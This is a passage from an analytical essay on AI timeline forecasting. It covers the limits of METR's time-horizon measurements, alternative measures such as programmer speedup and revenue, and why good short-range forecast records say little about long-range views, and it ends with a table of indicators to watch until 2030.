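METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours" in May 2026, and warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything longer with its existing tasks. Suppose, for example, that a set has five tasks longer than 16 hours, and a model has a 50% chance of solving each. It will solve at least four of them 19% of the time and at most one of them 19% of the time, so it could look much stronger or weaker than it is. Adding long tasks helps, but writing them and finding out how long they take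 people is slow and expensive when one task lasts a month.

The 80% time horizon is shorter, so METR can keep measuring it for longer. If it doubled every four months, it would pass 16 hours in early 2027.

This is bad timing, because the views differ most about what comes next. The AI Futures Project estimates that a model on *AI 2027*'s schedule would have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. Steady four-month doublings would give 12 hours. A reading of 120 hours would strongly favour the view that each doubling will be faster than the last, but METR would need longer tasks to recognise it, because a result of "at least 16 hours" is compatible with both views.

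The two alternatives the group has added to its model also have problems. Lifland and colleagues now give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it is clearer what value an automated coder would need on this measure, though they admit that time horizons are easier to measure. Programmers' own estimates of the speedup can be badly wrong. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

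The other alternative is revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Companies count revenue more carefully than time saved, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power is left for customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. The group expects that growth to slow, so it uses a median of five- to sevenfold a year.

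### Why a good record may not carry over to distant dates

Two forecasters might both expect AI to keep improving at its recent rate until the end of 2028. One expects that rate to continue afterward, while the other expects a shortage of money to slow progress sharply. Because they make the same forecasts for 2027 and 2028, even a perfect record over those years would have a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether progress slows after 2028, and so would not change the odds.

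Most forecasts scored so far have this weakness, because people could do well on them by extending a trend by a year or two. Sarma and colleagues add that someone can be well calibrated on precise questions, such as whether a model will score above 90% on a test by a given year, and poorly calibrated on vague ones about human-level intelligence. They cite an analysis of 95 older AI timeline predictions, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' or from predictions that had already failed.

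A bad record on short-range forecasts still gives some reason to doubt a forecaster's long-range ones. Someone who expected mathematics to stay beyond AI until the 2050s misjudged what today's methods can do, and probably relied on the same misjudgment for distant dates. Checking forecasts over two years can therefore rule out some reasons for a long timeline, but it is little help in judging the rest.

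It helps to ask forecasters what they expect to happen before their predicted date. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had included intermediate ones. It then worked out what would have to happen in the years before 2027 for the prediction to come true.

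### What to watch until 2030

Sarma and colleagues propose that planners reconsider long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. The share of research automated is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies may need that much automation just to sustain the current rate of progress. The speed at which AI improves once the share is high is a better measure.

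The thresholds below are rough judgements based on recent trends, and anyone with better data should change them, preferably before the results come in. Readings between the two thresholds would barely change the odds. A single reading shouldn't settle the matter. For example, spending could level off in 2029 and transformative AI could still arrive by 2036 if AI had already learned to improve itself. The indicators of slow diffusion are the least decisive, because short timelines don't require most companies to benefit from AI by 2030.

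| Cause of delay | What to measure | Latest reading | Expected if timelines are short | Expected if this cause is delaying AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2029 | $720–740 billion planned for 2026 | Over $1.5 trillion | Under $1.1 trillion |
| Chips and power | Growth in the world's AI computing power during 2029 | About threefold a year | At least 2.5-fold | Under 1.8-fold |
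| War | Taiwan's exports of AI chips up to 2030 | Continuing | No break longer than a few months | Most exports stop for over a year |
| Law or agreement | Limits on AI training and research in both the US and China by 2030 | Voluntary pauses by companies | None, or only safety tests before release | Inspectors have enforced strict limits for at least two years |
| Missing method | AI's improvement over six months in an unfamiliar office job in 2028 | No good public measure | About as much as a new employee's | Little, unless the developer retrains it |
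| Missing method | Practice AI needs to finish a long, new video game in 2028 | No good public measure | About as much as a person needs | Many times as much |
| Weak self-improvement | Speed of progress on well-specified tests in 2028, compared with the pace before October 2025 | About 2 times at Anthropic | Over 4 times | Under 2.5 times, even if AI does most of the research |
| Missing method or weak self-improvement | Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2028, if METR has long enough tasks | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | 760 hours or more | Under 200 hours |
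| Slow diffusion | Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit in 2029 | 37% | Over 70% | Under 50% |
| Slow diffusion | American firms using AI at the end of 2030 | 22% | Over 75% | About 50% or less |
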